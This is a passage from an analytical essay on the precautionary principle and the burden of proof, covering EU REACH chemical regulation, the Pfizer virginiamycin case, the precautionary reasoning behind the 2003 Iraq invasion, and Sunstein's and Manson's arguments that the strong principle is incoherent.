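Pesticides allow a more direct comparison, because the EPA regulates both them and other chemicals. It requires more than a hundred studies and tests from a company that wants to register a pesticide, while under the 1976 act it had no toxicity data on most industrial chemicals. Pesticides warrant closer scrutiny because they are meant to kill living things, but that hardly explains such a large difference. Companies can also meet the pesticide standard, since they have to show that a product will do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which is much less than showing that it is harmless.

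The largest experiment is REACH, the European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation. In the thirty years before it, European regulators had required only 70 risk assessments, although more than 30,000 chemicals were in production in quantities above one tonne. Under REACH, companies had to register every chemical they made or imported in quantities above one tonne a year. The final deadline passed in May 2018, after a ten-year phase-in (HBW Insight, *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*). From ten tonnes a year, companies must also supply basic toxicity data, a requirement known by the slogan "No Data, No Market".

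REACH has stricter rules for substances "of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in the food chain. A manufacturer must stop selling these by a set date unless it wins an authorisation, for example by showing that the benefits to society outweigh the risks. It must also look into safer substitutes. The European Commission expected about 1,500 chemicals, or 5 percent of the total, to fall into this group. REACH therefore reverses the burden of production for most chemicals but the burden of persuasion for only a few.

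Companies sent in their files, but many were poor. By the end of 2017 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had checked 1,952 registrations. According to CHEManager's *ECHA Publishes Progress Report 2017*, the vast majority lacked important safety information, often about genetic damage or harm to unborn offspring. The agency had mostly picked files it suspected had gaps, so the average file was probably better.

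More recent checks also found many gaps. ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency made 214 checks in 2025, covering nearly 1,200 registrations and again concentrating on files with possible gaps. The checks led to 208 requests for more data. ECHA also received 241 replies to its current and earlier requests and judged 70 percent of them sufficient, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). Between 2009 and 2025 the agency checked a little over 30 percent of the substances that companies had registered before 2019 in amounts of at least 100 tonnes a year.

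ECHA's latest five-year review, covering 2021 to 2025, found that the files had improved. But many substances were still waiting for a full evaluation, according to a summary on the EU Transition Pathways website. The workload of the agency's scientific committees had also grown, which SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* describes as a limitation of the system. *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action*, a response to the review by the campaign group HEJSupport, criticizes the continuing delays to many planned restrictions on hazardous chemicals.

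The most likely explanation for this mixed record is that REACH lets a company onto the market once it submits a file, which the agency may not examine closely for years. Until then, a bad file secures access nearly as well as a good one. The FDA must be convinced before the first sale, so a company gains nothing by applying early with weak evidence.

In Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, the default favours sale. Companies could carry over their European registrations and supply the data later. HSE, the British safety regulator, reports in *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* that most of the files it had received by the end of 2025 therefore contained little data. Companies formally bear the burden of production, but they can keep selling without meeting it.

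### Proving a negative

Critics object that safety is the absence of harm, and that no finite amount of evidence can prove an absence. The science writer Ronald Bailey compared the strong principle to making a newborn baby prove that it will never become a serial killer.

The difficulty is easy to put into numbers. Suppose n people are exposed to the softener and none of them falls ill. If the true risk to each person is p, the chance of seeing no illness is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that the study cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

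(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 healthy volunteers, the company can rule out a risk greater than about one in 1,000. To rule out a risk greater than one in a million, it would need three million. With n volunteers the limit is about 3/n, which never reaches zero however many people take part. The result also covers only the illnesses researchers looked for, over the time they watched, so a two-year study cannot rule out a cancer that takes twenty years to develop.

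The standard of proof can therefore decide the outcome by itself. If the law requires proof that the risk is below one in 500, the study of 3,000 people is enough. If the risk must be below one in a million, the same study falls short by a factor of about 1,000. If the law requires proof of zero risk, no study can provide it, so the company has no reason to run one. In the earlier example, testing would cost $1 million and earn nothing. A standard that nobody can meet removes the incentive to test, which is Sachs's best argument for reversing the burden. Developers who must show in advance that training an AI system will be safe face the same problem.

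Sachs rejects zero risk as "an undesirable and unattainable goal". He wants legislators to write the standard into each law, and suggests several, such as "no substantial risk", benefits greater than costs, or the best available safety technology. This is a good reply to Bailey, but it means a reversed burden does not by itself make a rule strict. A company might find it easier to prove that its product poses "no substantial risk" than to defend the product against a regulator who needs only slight evidence of harm to ban it.

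### The Pfizer judgment

The European courts faced this problem in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The European authorities feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people, so the Council of the European Union withdrew the additive's authorisation. Pfizer Animal Health, the only producer, sued. In June 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, refused to suspend the ban during the case. The title of the court's press release gave the reason: *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health* (1999).

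Pfizer argued that the authorities had made errors in assessing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all its claims in September 2002, according to a UN Environment Programme case summary (UNEP 2002). But its judgment, in case T-13/99, also set limits on precaution. In passages quoted in the *German Law Journal* article *Precautionary Principle*, the court held that the authorities did not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk" but could not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Before taking precautions, they had to assess how likely and how serious the harm would be.

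Under the judgment, the authorities must first produce some scientific evidence of a danger. This removes the most unreasonable form of the demand to prove a negative, since anyone can imagine a way a product might do harm, and a company could spend forever disproving such possibilities. The requirement to assess probability also separates the court's approach from the literal one percent doctrine.

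Virginiamycin was already on the market, so the court was deciding what the authorities needed to withdraw a permission, not what a company needs to obtain one. The court required more than conjecture but less than conclusive proof, and gave no figure for how much evidence within that wide range would be enough. The judgment protects companies from bans based on pure speculation, but it does not establish what evidence would keep a product on sale once there is some sign of danger.

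### A test stated in advance

A reversed burden of proof does what Sachs wants only if the party bearing it can meet it by passing a test stated in advance. Suppose the agency requires the softener to pass a two-year feeding study at a hundred times the expected dose, with no more tumours than in untreated animals. The company then knows what to pay for, and the agency knows when to approve the softener. But if the agency only requires the company to prove the softener safe, officials can respond to every good result by asking for another study, and the burden becomes a ban that the company cannot lift.

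A fixed test will miss dangers that its designers did not think of. Chlorofluorocarbons have very low toxicity, so they could have passed a demanding animal study and still damaged the ozone layer. Regulators therefore need the power to add tests and reopen approvals. The burden of proof can remain fair as long as they announce each new test before judging anyone by it.

The condition is hardest to satisfy when a party must prove that it is not hiding something. A company can submit a chemical for testing, but a government accused of having secret weapons has nothing comparable to submit, and inspectors can always ask to search one more building. The United States and its allies placed this kind of burden on Saddam Hussein.

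## From the doctrine to the invasion of Iraq

The demand that Iraq prove it had no hidden weapons followed a change in American strategy that the White House announced in September 2002, six months before the invasion. During the Cold War the United States had relied mainly on deterrence, the threat of retaliation so severe that no enemy would attack. The *National Security Strategy* of 2002 argued that deterrence would not work against terrorists who wanted to die, and was less likely to work against "rogue states" whose leaders took greater risks. Such states might also give terrorists weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological). In his introduction to the strategy, Bush promised to act against these threats "before they are fully formed".

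### Pre-emptive and preventive war

Lawyers distinguish pre-emptive war, which answers an imminent threat such as an army massing on the border, from preventive war, which is an attack on a state that poses no imminent threat, to stop a threat that might grow. Stern and Wiener cite the traditional legal test, which only pre-emptive war can pass. Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out the test after British forces raided an American ship, the *Caroline*, in 1837. He accepted a first strike only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

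The *National Security Strategy* proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat", because an enemy could hide a biological weapon and use it without warning. It called this policy pre-emption, but the policy also covered states that had not decided to attack anyone, and attacking such a state would be preventive war. Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, says the document attracted attention because it seemed to claim a broad new right to use force against latent threats.

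The strategy therefore lowered the threshold for war. The older rule required signs that an attack was coming, but now a hostile state's pursuit of weapons of mass destruction could be enough, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". This wording allows for doubt about when and where the enemy will attack, but assumes that an attack will come.

Stern and Wiener regard this as the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. The terms are confusing because environmental lawyers often use "prevention" for action against known risks and "precaution" for action against uncertain ones. Preventive war therefore corresponds to precautionary regulation, and pre-emptive war to preventive regulation.

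The strategy was more careful about the response, stating that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat and would always weigh the consequences of its actions. A government that kept this promise would have followed the modest reading of Cheney's remark rather than the literal one.

### The case for war in October 2002

In early October the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a formal joint assessment that senators had requested before voting on the use of force. It judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The agencies had little confidence in any judgement about whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda.

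On 7 October Bush presented the threat to the public in a speech in Cincinnati, published as *President Bush Outlines Iraqi Threat*. He stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. He was less definite about how close Saddam was to a nuclear bomb, saying "we don't know exactly, and that's the problem". He recalled that before the 1991 Gulf War the best intelligence had put Iraq eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon, and that inspectors later concluded it would probably have had one by 1993. He said Americans could not wait for final proof, "the smoking gun", because it might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud".

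This reasoning follows the precautionary principle in treating uncertainty as a reason to act. Bush went further when he said that Americans had "every reason to assume the worst". He also said that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give a weapon to terrorists, but he did not say how likely this was. In a letter to the Senate Intelligence Committee dated the same day, the CIA reported that Saddam seemed for the time being to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably become much less restrained if he thought an American attack was inevitable.

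The letter identified a countervailing risk, that the war could cause the attack it was meant to prevent. Bush acknowledged that a regime facing its end might try "cruel and desperate measures", and said its generals should refuse such orders. To people who worried that removing Saddam would make things worse, he replied that the situation "could hardly get worse". He called waiting the riskiest option, and had described its worst outcome, a nuclear explosion, in detail. Maximin requires comparing that outcome with the worst outcome of invading, which he did not do.

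### Asking Iraq to prove a negative

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and required it to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. Inspectors returned later that month, after four years away. In December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages and denied having any banned weapons. That month the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said the burden of proof lay with Saddam. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under President Bill Clinton, agreed.

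Stern and Wiener see this as a reversal of the burden of proof, because in the 1990s the United States and the Security Council had needed evidence of weapons before taking further action. The reversal was less complete than they suggest. The 1991 ceasefire terms had already required Iraq to declare and destroy its weapons, and it had hidden a biological programme until 1995. There was also a good reason to place the burden on Iraq, because Iraq had the best access to the information. Sachs gives the same reason for placing the burden on chemical companies.

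A government can sometimes prove that it has disarmed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and then let international inspectors study its records, visit its sites and interview its staff. American officials held South Africa up as an example to Iraq. But Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 and could not fully document what it had done. Stern and Wiener point out that if Iraq disclosed some weapons, people would suspect that it had more, and if it denied having any, they would accuse it of stonewalling.

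By March 2003 the inspectors had carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said that Iraq had still not answered every question about its old arsenal, and that the remaining work would take months. He later complained that the Bush administration had treated weapons that were "unaccounted for" as "existing".

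It is possible to estimate how much an empty search should change someone's mind. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks that if it does, inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding some. If there are no weapons, they will certainly find none. The probability that there are weapons, after they have found nothing, is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.64

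The official should now be about 64 percent sure. If Iraq is so good at hiding weapons that inspectors have only a 20 percent chance of finding them, the figure falls only to about 88 percent. Iraq's history of deception was therefore a reason to expect a small change. But inspectors are always at least as likely to find nothing if there are no weapons as if there are some, so an empty search can't by itself be evidence that weapons exist. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, which Stern and Wiener summarise, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded by the inspectors' failure to find weapons.

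Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and he told the council that these were facts based on solid intelligence. The Canadian foreign minister, Bill Graham, said the speech amounted to "a transfer of the burden of proof from the United States to Saddam Hussein". Powell claimed to have positive proof of the weapons, but he also argued that Iraq's failure to account for its old ones was enough to condemn it. This second argument did not depend on the positive evidence, much of which turned out to be false. The main source for the mobile laboratories, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, had made them up.

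On 17 March Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. By then no document or inspection could have met Iraq's burden of proof, because Saddam could avoid war only by giving up power. The invasion began on 20 March.

### Blair and the balance of risk

Tony Blair asked the House of Commons to approve the war on 18 March, in a speech that LabourList reprinted as *This is a tough choice, but it is also a stark one* (2016). He said the choice was to stand British troops down and turn back or to "hold firm". He did not include the option of giving the inspectors the months that Blix had asked for.

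Blair made his most explicitly precautionary argument a year later, when searchers had still found no weapons. *The Precautionary Principle* (Runciman, 2004) examines the speech, which Blair gave in his constituency, Sedgefield. Blair conceded that sensible people could think Iraq had posed no immediate threat, but asked them to consider the "balance of risk". If he was wrong, Saddam had no weapons, but if his opponents were wrong, terrorists might obtain weapons capable of mass murder, which would be far worse. By this reasoning, the failure to find weapons did not settle whether the war had been right.

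Part of Blair's argument is sound, since a decision can be reasonable on the evidence available and still turn out badly. But his comparison omits the people whom a mistaken war would kill. Runciman also notes that Blair, in a speech defending the war as a precaution, said this was "not a time to err on the side of caution". Runciman argues that a leader who can call both caution and boldness precautionary can use the principle to justify anything.

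Runciman thinks a better argument for the war would have compared risks that people could at least roughly predict. Nobody knew whether al-Qaeda was more likely to get a nuclear weapon from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan, but a war with Iraq would clearly be less dangerous than one with either of the others. It would also be less dangerous in 2003 than five or ten years later if Saddam grew stronger. When people asked Blair in private why he had chosen Saddam, he liked to answer, "Because we can". To make this argument in public, he would have had to show that he had planned for a bad aftermath and admit that the war might provoke more terrorism, at least for a time. Runciman thinks Blair could not have defended the war on those terms.

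### What the inquiries found

Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical and biological weapons soon after the 1991 war. It had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, and had kept others guessing about his weapons partly to deter Iran, which helps explain why he acted as if he had something to hide.

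The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that most of the main judgements in the October estimate were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. The United States had had no sources of its own in Iraq reporting on these weapons since 1998. Officials had told intelligence officers to uncover the weapons programmes, not to find out whether they existed. In 2005 a commission appointed by Bush and led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman called the agencies "dead wrong". It found that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq had no weapons. The analysts had therefore reversed the burden of proof in their own assessments before politicians did so in public.

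This reversal was more damaging than the public one. A government may reasonably act on weak evidence, but it needs to know the evidence is weak. If analysts assume the worst when they estimate the danger, and leaders assume the worst again when they choose the response, they count the same caution twice, perhaps without anyone noticing.

In Britain, an inquiry led by Lord Butler reported in 2004 that the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq had gone to the "outer limits" of the available intelligence and left out warnings about how thin that intelligence was. The dossier's famous claim that Iraq could use weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes referred to battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not say so.

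John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, examined the decision to invade as well as the intelligence. It found that Saddam posed no imminent threat, that ministers presented their judgements about his weapons with unjustified certainty, and that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. It also found that Blair had been warned that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaeda and might put Iraqi weapons into terrorists' hands.

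The missed danger of September 11 made this false alarm more likely. The Butler report describes how memories of past failures can lead intelligence agencies to overestimate the next threat. The political scientist Peter Feaver lists eleven such failures between 1949 and 2003, including Iraq itself in 1991, in which a country's weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than American intelligence had believed. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, adds that analysts have a personal reason to predict the worst, because they may lose their jobs if they miss a threat, but people are usually too relieved to punish anyone when a dire prediction fails to come true.

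Blair said that September 11 had changed his view of the danger. Bush drew a similar lesson even from the intelligence failure in Iraq. When he received the commission's report on how badly the agencies had overestimated the threat, he said that underestimating a threat could lead to tens of thousands of deaths.

### How far the doctrine caused the war

Officials made the public case for war by claiming to know that Iraq had weapons, so they didn't need Cheney's rule about one percent chances. Cheney himself said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" about it, and Tenet told Bush that the case was a "slam dunk". If they had based the public case on that rule, they could have admitted that they were unsure.

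But even if Saddam had the weapons, he would have had to use them against the United States or give them to terrorists, and officials had little evidence that he would do either. Judis (2006) reports in *Panic Attack* that, according to Suskind, Cheney applied the rule to the possibility that Saddam would develop a nuclear weapon and pass it to terrorists. Judis identifies a second argument used in place of evidence, which he calls the "madman theory". If Saddam was insane, as Bush and other supporters of the war suggested, the fear of retaliation would not restrain him. Judis thinks that Saddam had made terrible miscalculations but was not mad, and that documents captured after the invasion show he was mainly concerned with threats from inside Iraq.

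Suppose officials were 95 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought there was a 2 percent chance that an armed Iraq would give one to terrorists. The chance of a transfer would be 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9 percent. If better analysis had reduced their confidence in the weapons to 50 percent, the chance of a transfer would have fallen to 1 percent, which would still have met Cheney's 1 percent threshold. On these invented figures, someone who followed the doctrine literally could have supported the war even if intelligence agencies had accurately reported how little anyone knew. Officials claimed certainty in public, which suggests that they did not expect Congress, voters or allies to accept a war on those terms.

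The doctrine also doesn't explain why the United States invaded Iraq in particular. Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and its scientists had met bin Laden. North Korea's nuclear programme was more advanced than Iraq's. A one percent rule would have required drastic action against both, so the choice of Iraq must have depended on other things.

Suskind himself gives another motive. Officials he interviewed said the main purpose of the invasion was to make an example of Saddam and frighten other governments out of seeking such weapons or defying the United States. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Stern and Wiener quote, argued that even if the inflated estimates had been right, the danger was "too remote to justify the effort". He found the war easier to understand as part of a plan to spread democracy and stability in the Middle East. Congress had also made removing Saddam official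 American policy in 1998, before September 11. In *Blair's War on Terror*, Holland traces part of Blair's case for the war to the doctrine of "international community" that Blair had developed in 1999, around the time of the war in Kosovo.

The historian Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), which draws on interviews with many of the officials involved, gives more weight to fear. In Leffler's account, Bush made the decision himself and was not led into it by Cheney. He was frightened of another attack, confident in American power and too optimistic about what it could achieve. At first he hoped the threat of force would make Saddam disarm or leave. Some critics think Leffler relies too heavily on officials' later accounts of their motives. The political scientist Ahsan Butt had argued instead, in 2019, that the United States fought mainly to demonstrate its power.

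These accounts are compatible with the doctrine having played a limited role. Fear of a catastrophic attack made war seem urgent and made the gaps in the evidence easier to accept. But the public case for war depended on false claims of certainty, and the choice of Iraq depended on its weakness, its history and the hope of changing the region. The evidence does not show that the United States would have stayed out of Iraq if Cheney had never made his remark.

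### Counting the consequences

The war can be judged by its results, whatever its causes. Stern and Wiener weigh the reduction in the target risk (here, an attack with Iraqi weapons of mass destruction) and any side benefits against the costs and the countervailing risks. They recommend making this comparison before acting as well as afterwards, and propose a White House review body to require it.

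The economist William Nordhaus published a forecast of the costs of a war with Iraq in 2002. He assumed a short and successful war for his low figure, and a long occupation, damage to Iraq's oil industry and continuing resistance for his high figure.

| Cost over ten years, in billions of 2002 dollars | Short, favourable war | Long, unfavourable war |
|---|---|---|
| Direct military spending | 50 | 140 |
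| Occupation and peacekeeping | 75 | 500 |
| Reconstruction and nation-building | 30 | 105 |
| Humanitarian aid | 1 | 10 |
| Effect on oil markets | −40 | 778 |
| Effect on the wider economy | −17 | 391 |
| Total | 99 | 1,924 |

A minus sign indicates a gain. The cost of the invasion is a small part of the high total, most of which comes from what might happen afterwards. Nordhaus did not count deaths or estimate the war's benefits. The Bush administration seemed to expect a cost below $100 billion, and its economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey apparently lost his job after saying publicly that it might be $100 billion to $200 billion.

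Another forecast favoured war. In 2003 the economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel compared an invasion with containing Saddam for about thirty more years. They expected the war to cost about $125 billion and kill about 35,000 people, but to save $630 billion and at least 200,000 lives. They left out the effect on oil prices and the chance that the war would increase terrorism. Their cost estimate was already badly out of date by 2005, when the economists Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec calculated that in less than three years the war had caused about $428 billion in losses, including the value of lives lost, and prevented about $116 billion in losses.

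The totals have since grown much larger. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria since 2003, and that care for veterans until 2050 would bring the total to about $2.9 trillion. It also estimated that violence had directly killed roughly 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq, most of them civilians. These figures include the later war against the Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq.

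At $6.5 million a life, the 500,000 deaths in Stern and Wiener's hypothetical attack are a loss of $3.25 trillion. We can generously assume that the war was certain to prevent the attack, and ignore its other effects. The formula for the threshold probability then makes the war worth fighting if the chance of attack was above 3 percent at Nordhaus's low cost, or above 59 percent at his high cost. Officials who expected a cheap war could have justified it on a fairly small probability, though not on 1 percent. Someone who took the high-cost scenario seriously would have needed to think an attack more likely than not.

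Counting the dead raises the threshold further. If 280,000 lives lost in Iraq matter as much as 280,000 lost in an American city, those deaths alone equal 56 percent of the harm in the hypothetical attack. The $1.8 trillion in spending adds another 55 percent, so the war did more harm than the attack would have done, unless its side benefits made up the difference.

The largest possible side benefit is the lives of Iraqis whom Saddam would have killed. Davis, Murphy and Topel expected the war to save 10,000 to 20,000 a year, which would be 200,000 to 400,000 over twenty years. This could offset all the deaths in the war, but the estimate is hard to defend. It assumes that people would have kept dying at the same rate as in the previous two decades, when they died from the Iran–Iraq war and international sanctions as well as the regime's killings. Other governments could have eased the sanctions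 without invading.

Supporters also credited the war with persuading Libya to give up its nuclear programme in 2003. Others point out that its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had been trying to make a deal for years. The war didn't deter North Korea from testing its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

In hindsight, the reduction in the target risk is the hardest of the war's benefits to defend. Because Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, the war could only have prevented Saddam from building new ones later. In 2006, Stern and Wiener thought the war might have slightly reduced the risk of an attack with such weapons, left it unchanged or increased it. The occupation helped al-Qaeda recruit, and about 380 tons of high explosives disappeared from Iraqi stores that international inspectors had sealed.

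Some of the countervailing risks would have been greater if the intelligence had been right. If Iraq had possessed large stocks of germs and nerve gas, Saddam could have used them when American troops approached, or looters could have sold them in the chaos that followed. The months of preparation for the invasion would also have given him time to move them. In the formula, stronger evidence of weapons raises p, the probability of an attack, but it also raises K, the expected harm from the war.

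### Whether a careful principle would have allowed the war

The French economist Olivier Godard argued in 2003 that the Iraq war did not follow from well-developed versions of the precautionary principle, such as the European Commission's guidance of 2000. These versions require a scientific assessment of the risk, a weighing of costs and benefits, and proportionate measures that officials can revise as they learn more. Stern and Wiener reply that the war fits the more aggressive versions, which lack these safeguards. Their reply does not refute Godard's main point, since they call for much the same analysis themselves.

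Patterson and McLean (2010), in *Misleading and dangerous*, reach a similar conclusion, that the invasion was based less on the precautionary principle than on the idea of preventive war. Their four tests are whether a government accepts the limits of its intelligence, considers alternatives, responds in proportion and reverses the burden of persuasion. In an earlier study of Blair's speeches, *A precautionary approach to foreign policy* (2006), they also found problems in applying the principle to Iraq, but thought that weaker forms of it might be useful in foreign policy.

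How the strong precautionary principle applies to Iraq depends on which activity needs justifying. Bush and Blair treated Saddam's supposed weapons as the dangerous activity, so Iraq had to prove that it was safe. McLean, Patterson and Williams, in *Risk assessment, policy-making and the limits of knowledge*, describe another possibility, in which preventive war is the risky innovation and the United States is its proponent. The United States would then have to persuade the Security Council, acting like a regulator, that an invasion was likely to be safe and effective. France and Germany, which wanted more inspections, would be the cautious side. The principle does not determine which description to use, and international politics has no universally accepted authority to decide between them.

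This disagreement would matter less under the Commission's guidelines, because officials would have to examine the risks of both acting and not acting, whoever bore the burden of proof. They would also have to consider milder measures, such as the inspections already in progress. Inspections cost little compared with a war. Unlike an invasion, they could also be provisional, because the Security Council could have extended them for a few months and then looked at the evidence again.

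## Whether the strong principle contradicts itself

In the debate over Iraq, someone could have used the strong precautionary principle to argue for or against the invasion, depending on whether they treated Saddam's supposed weapons or the war itself as the dangerous activity. Sunstein thinks almost every serious decision about risk is like this. If he is right, the principle forbids everything a government might do, including doing nothing. Martin Peterson offers a separate mathematical proof that the principle conflicts with other requirements that reasonable choices seem to meet. Both call the principle incoherent, but a reply to one argument usually doesn't address the other.

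Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, separates three things that a charge of incoherence might mean. First, the wording of the principle might contradict itself, for instance by telling regulators both to take a precaution and not to take it, but Ahteensuu finds that the usual versions don't do this. Second, the wording might be consistent but lead to contradictory instructions in practice. Third, people might use the principle inconsistently, invoking it against one risk and forgetting it when they discuss another, though people can misuse any principle this way. Sunstein's argument is about what happens when people apply the principle consistently.

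### Every option carries a risk

Sunstein attacks a rule that demands strict control of any scientifically plausible risk. Suppose a government applies this rule to nuclear power. Nobody can show that the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident is close to zero, so the rule requires the government to close its reactors. If the country burns more coal instead, the pollution will damage people's lungs and warm the climate, so the rule forbids that too. If the country uses neither, hospitals may lose power and people may freeze in their homes, which the rule also forbids.

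The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule forbids any option that might cause serious harm.
2. Every available option might cause serious harm.
3. The rule therefore forbids every available option.

The second premise is a claim about the world, so the rule does not contradict itself in the way that "close the reactors and keep them open" would. It is more like the rule that people must keep all their promises, which is consistent but impossible to obey for someone who has promised to be in two places at noon. A rule that people can hardly ever obey is still a bad guide, so its usefulness depends largely on how often every option is dangerous.

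Sunstein thinks this is the normal situation. A precaution can deprive people of something that would have protected them. Regulators who demand years of trials before allowing a new drug protect some patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. A precaution can also replace one danger with another, as when a country burns coal instead of using nuclear power, or when manufacturers replace asbestos with other substances that cause cancer. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein quotes the radiation specialist Maurice Tubiana, who thought the authorities should have compared the harm the evacuation prevented with the anxiety, depression and suicides it might cause.

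A precaution can be dangerous simply because it is expensive. In 2001 the American government was deciding whether to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and save an estimated 5 to 112 lives a year. Some researchers think expensive regulations kill people by making them poorer. One estimate is a death for every $7.25 million spent, which implies about 28 deaths a year from the new limit. Another is a death for every $15 million, which implies about 13. Sunstein does not endorse either figure, and some economists think such deaths are unlikely. But under the rule he is attacking, disputed evidence of serious harm is enough to require action. The rule therefore forbids both the old limit, which might kill 112 people a year, and the new one, which might kill 28.

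Other critics complain that the principle would make everyone poor, because governments would have to spend huge sums on remote dangers. Sunstein replies that a government following the principle would have to take precautions against poverty too. He objects that the principle gives no guidance, not that it gives bad guidance.

### How the principle can seem to give advice

Governments and campaigners who rely on the principle do not feel paralysed. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks, and he suggests several psychological causes besides probability neglect. One is loss aversion, which means disliking a loss more than liking a gain of the same size. It leads people to notice the patient whom a new drug kills more than the patient who would have lived if the drug had been on sale. People also tend to think of nature as kind and new technology as dangerous.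 They pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, so they worry about air travel but hardly think about heat waves, which are also deadly.

Most importantly for the paralysis argument, people often consider one problem at a time and overlook the side effects of the solution. Sunstein thinks this helps explain why experts and the public disagree about risk. Experts more often consider an activity's benefits and harms together, while other people may see only the harms.

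What the principle requires is clear when people consider only one risk. Someone who thinks only about reactor accidents will want to close the reactors as a precaution, while someone who thinks only about the climate will want to keep them open. Both can sincerely claim to be following the principle. Sunstein concludes that no society can be highly precautionary about every risk, and that a country known for caution has just chosen which risks to be cautious about.

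A person may have a good reason to concentrate on one risk, such as evidence that it is much larger than the others. But this reason comes from comparing the risks, which the strong principle does not require.

### Imaginary catastrophes

Sunstein's examples involve side effects for which there is at least some evidence, but Neil Manson's version of the argument needs none. It applies to rules that ban an activity if it could possibly cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Someone can always describe an equally terrible catastrophe that the ban might cause.

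Suppose a government bans coal because climate change might destroy civilisation. The ban might cause a depression, the depression might bring fanatics to power, and the fanatics might start a nuclear war that destroys civilisation. Nobody can prove this will not happen, so the strong principle forbids the ban as well as the coal.

In a 1999 article, Manson discussed the principle alongside Pascal's argument for believing in God. Pascal's argument faces a similar objection, because the same reasoning supports worshipping a rival god who punishes followers of the first.

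Manson's argument works against any ban based on a rule that requires no evidence. Sunstein's argument works even if the rule requires a little evidence, but only when there is a little evidence against every option. A defender of precaution therefore needs a different answer to each argument.

### Asking for a plausible mechanism

The simplest answer to Manson is to raise the standard of evidence. Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the principle from Daniel Steel's book that applies only if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists whereby an activity can lead to a catastrophe". Physicists have a testable explanation of how carbon dioxide traps heat, but nobody has a comparable account of how a coal ban would lead to nuclear war.

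This answer makes the principle less protective, because scientists may not discover a mechanism until long after the damage has begun. Companies had been selling chlorofluorocarbons for more than forty years when chemists worked out, in 1974, how they could destroy the ozone layer. Ahteensuu quotes the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, who thinks even cautious regulators would probably have allowed these chemicals, because they seemed harmless when they were new. If the principle requires a plausible mechanism, it is therefore no help in cases of ignorance, where some of its supporters think it matters most.

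Regulators also have to decide which mechanisms are plausible. The story about the coal ban is not absurd, since the depression of the 1930s helped bring Hitler to power. But each step is unlikely, and the whole sequence is very unlikely. Officials who dismiss the story for this reason are using probability, just as they would if they openly adopted a de minimis threshold, so they can no longer claim to be acting on the worst case alone.

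Requiring a known mechanism of harm does little to answer Sunstein, because he already assumes that a risk must be scientifically plausible before the principle applies. Coal smoke, for example, would meet the requirement, because doctors know how it damages the lungs.

### Applying the principle to its own remedy

Steel's main answer to Sunstein is a requirement he calls consistency. A version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. If it does, regulators have to change the version or look for a different precaution.

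For example, a version that covers both reactor accidents and severe climate change cannot recommend replacing nuclear plants with coal plants. It might recommend replacing them with wind and solar power, if these could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. Sunstein mentions this option but notes that in 2003 the alternatives were expensive and not always practical. But the expense may not matter if the version covers only catastrophes, because higher electricity bills are not usually catastrophic. The claim that every option is forbidden would then be false.

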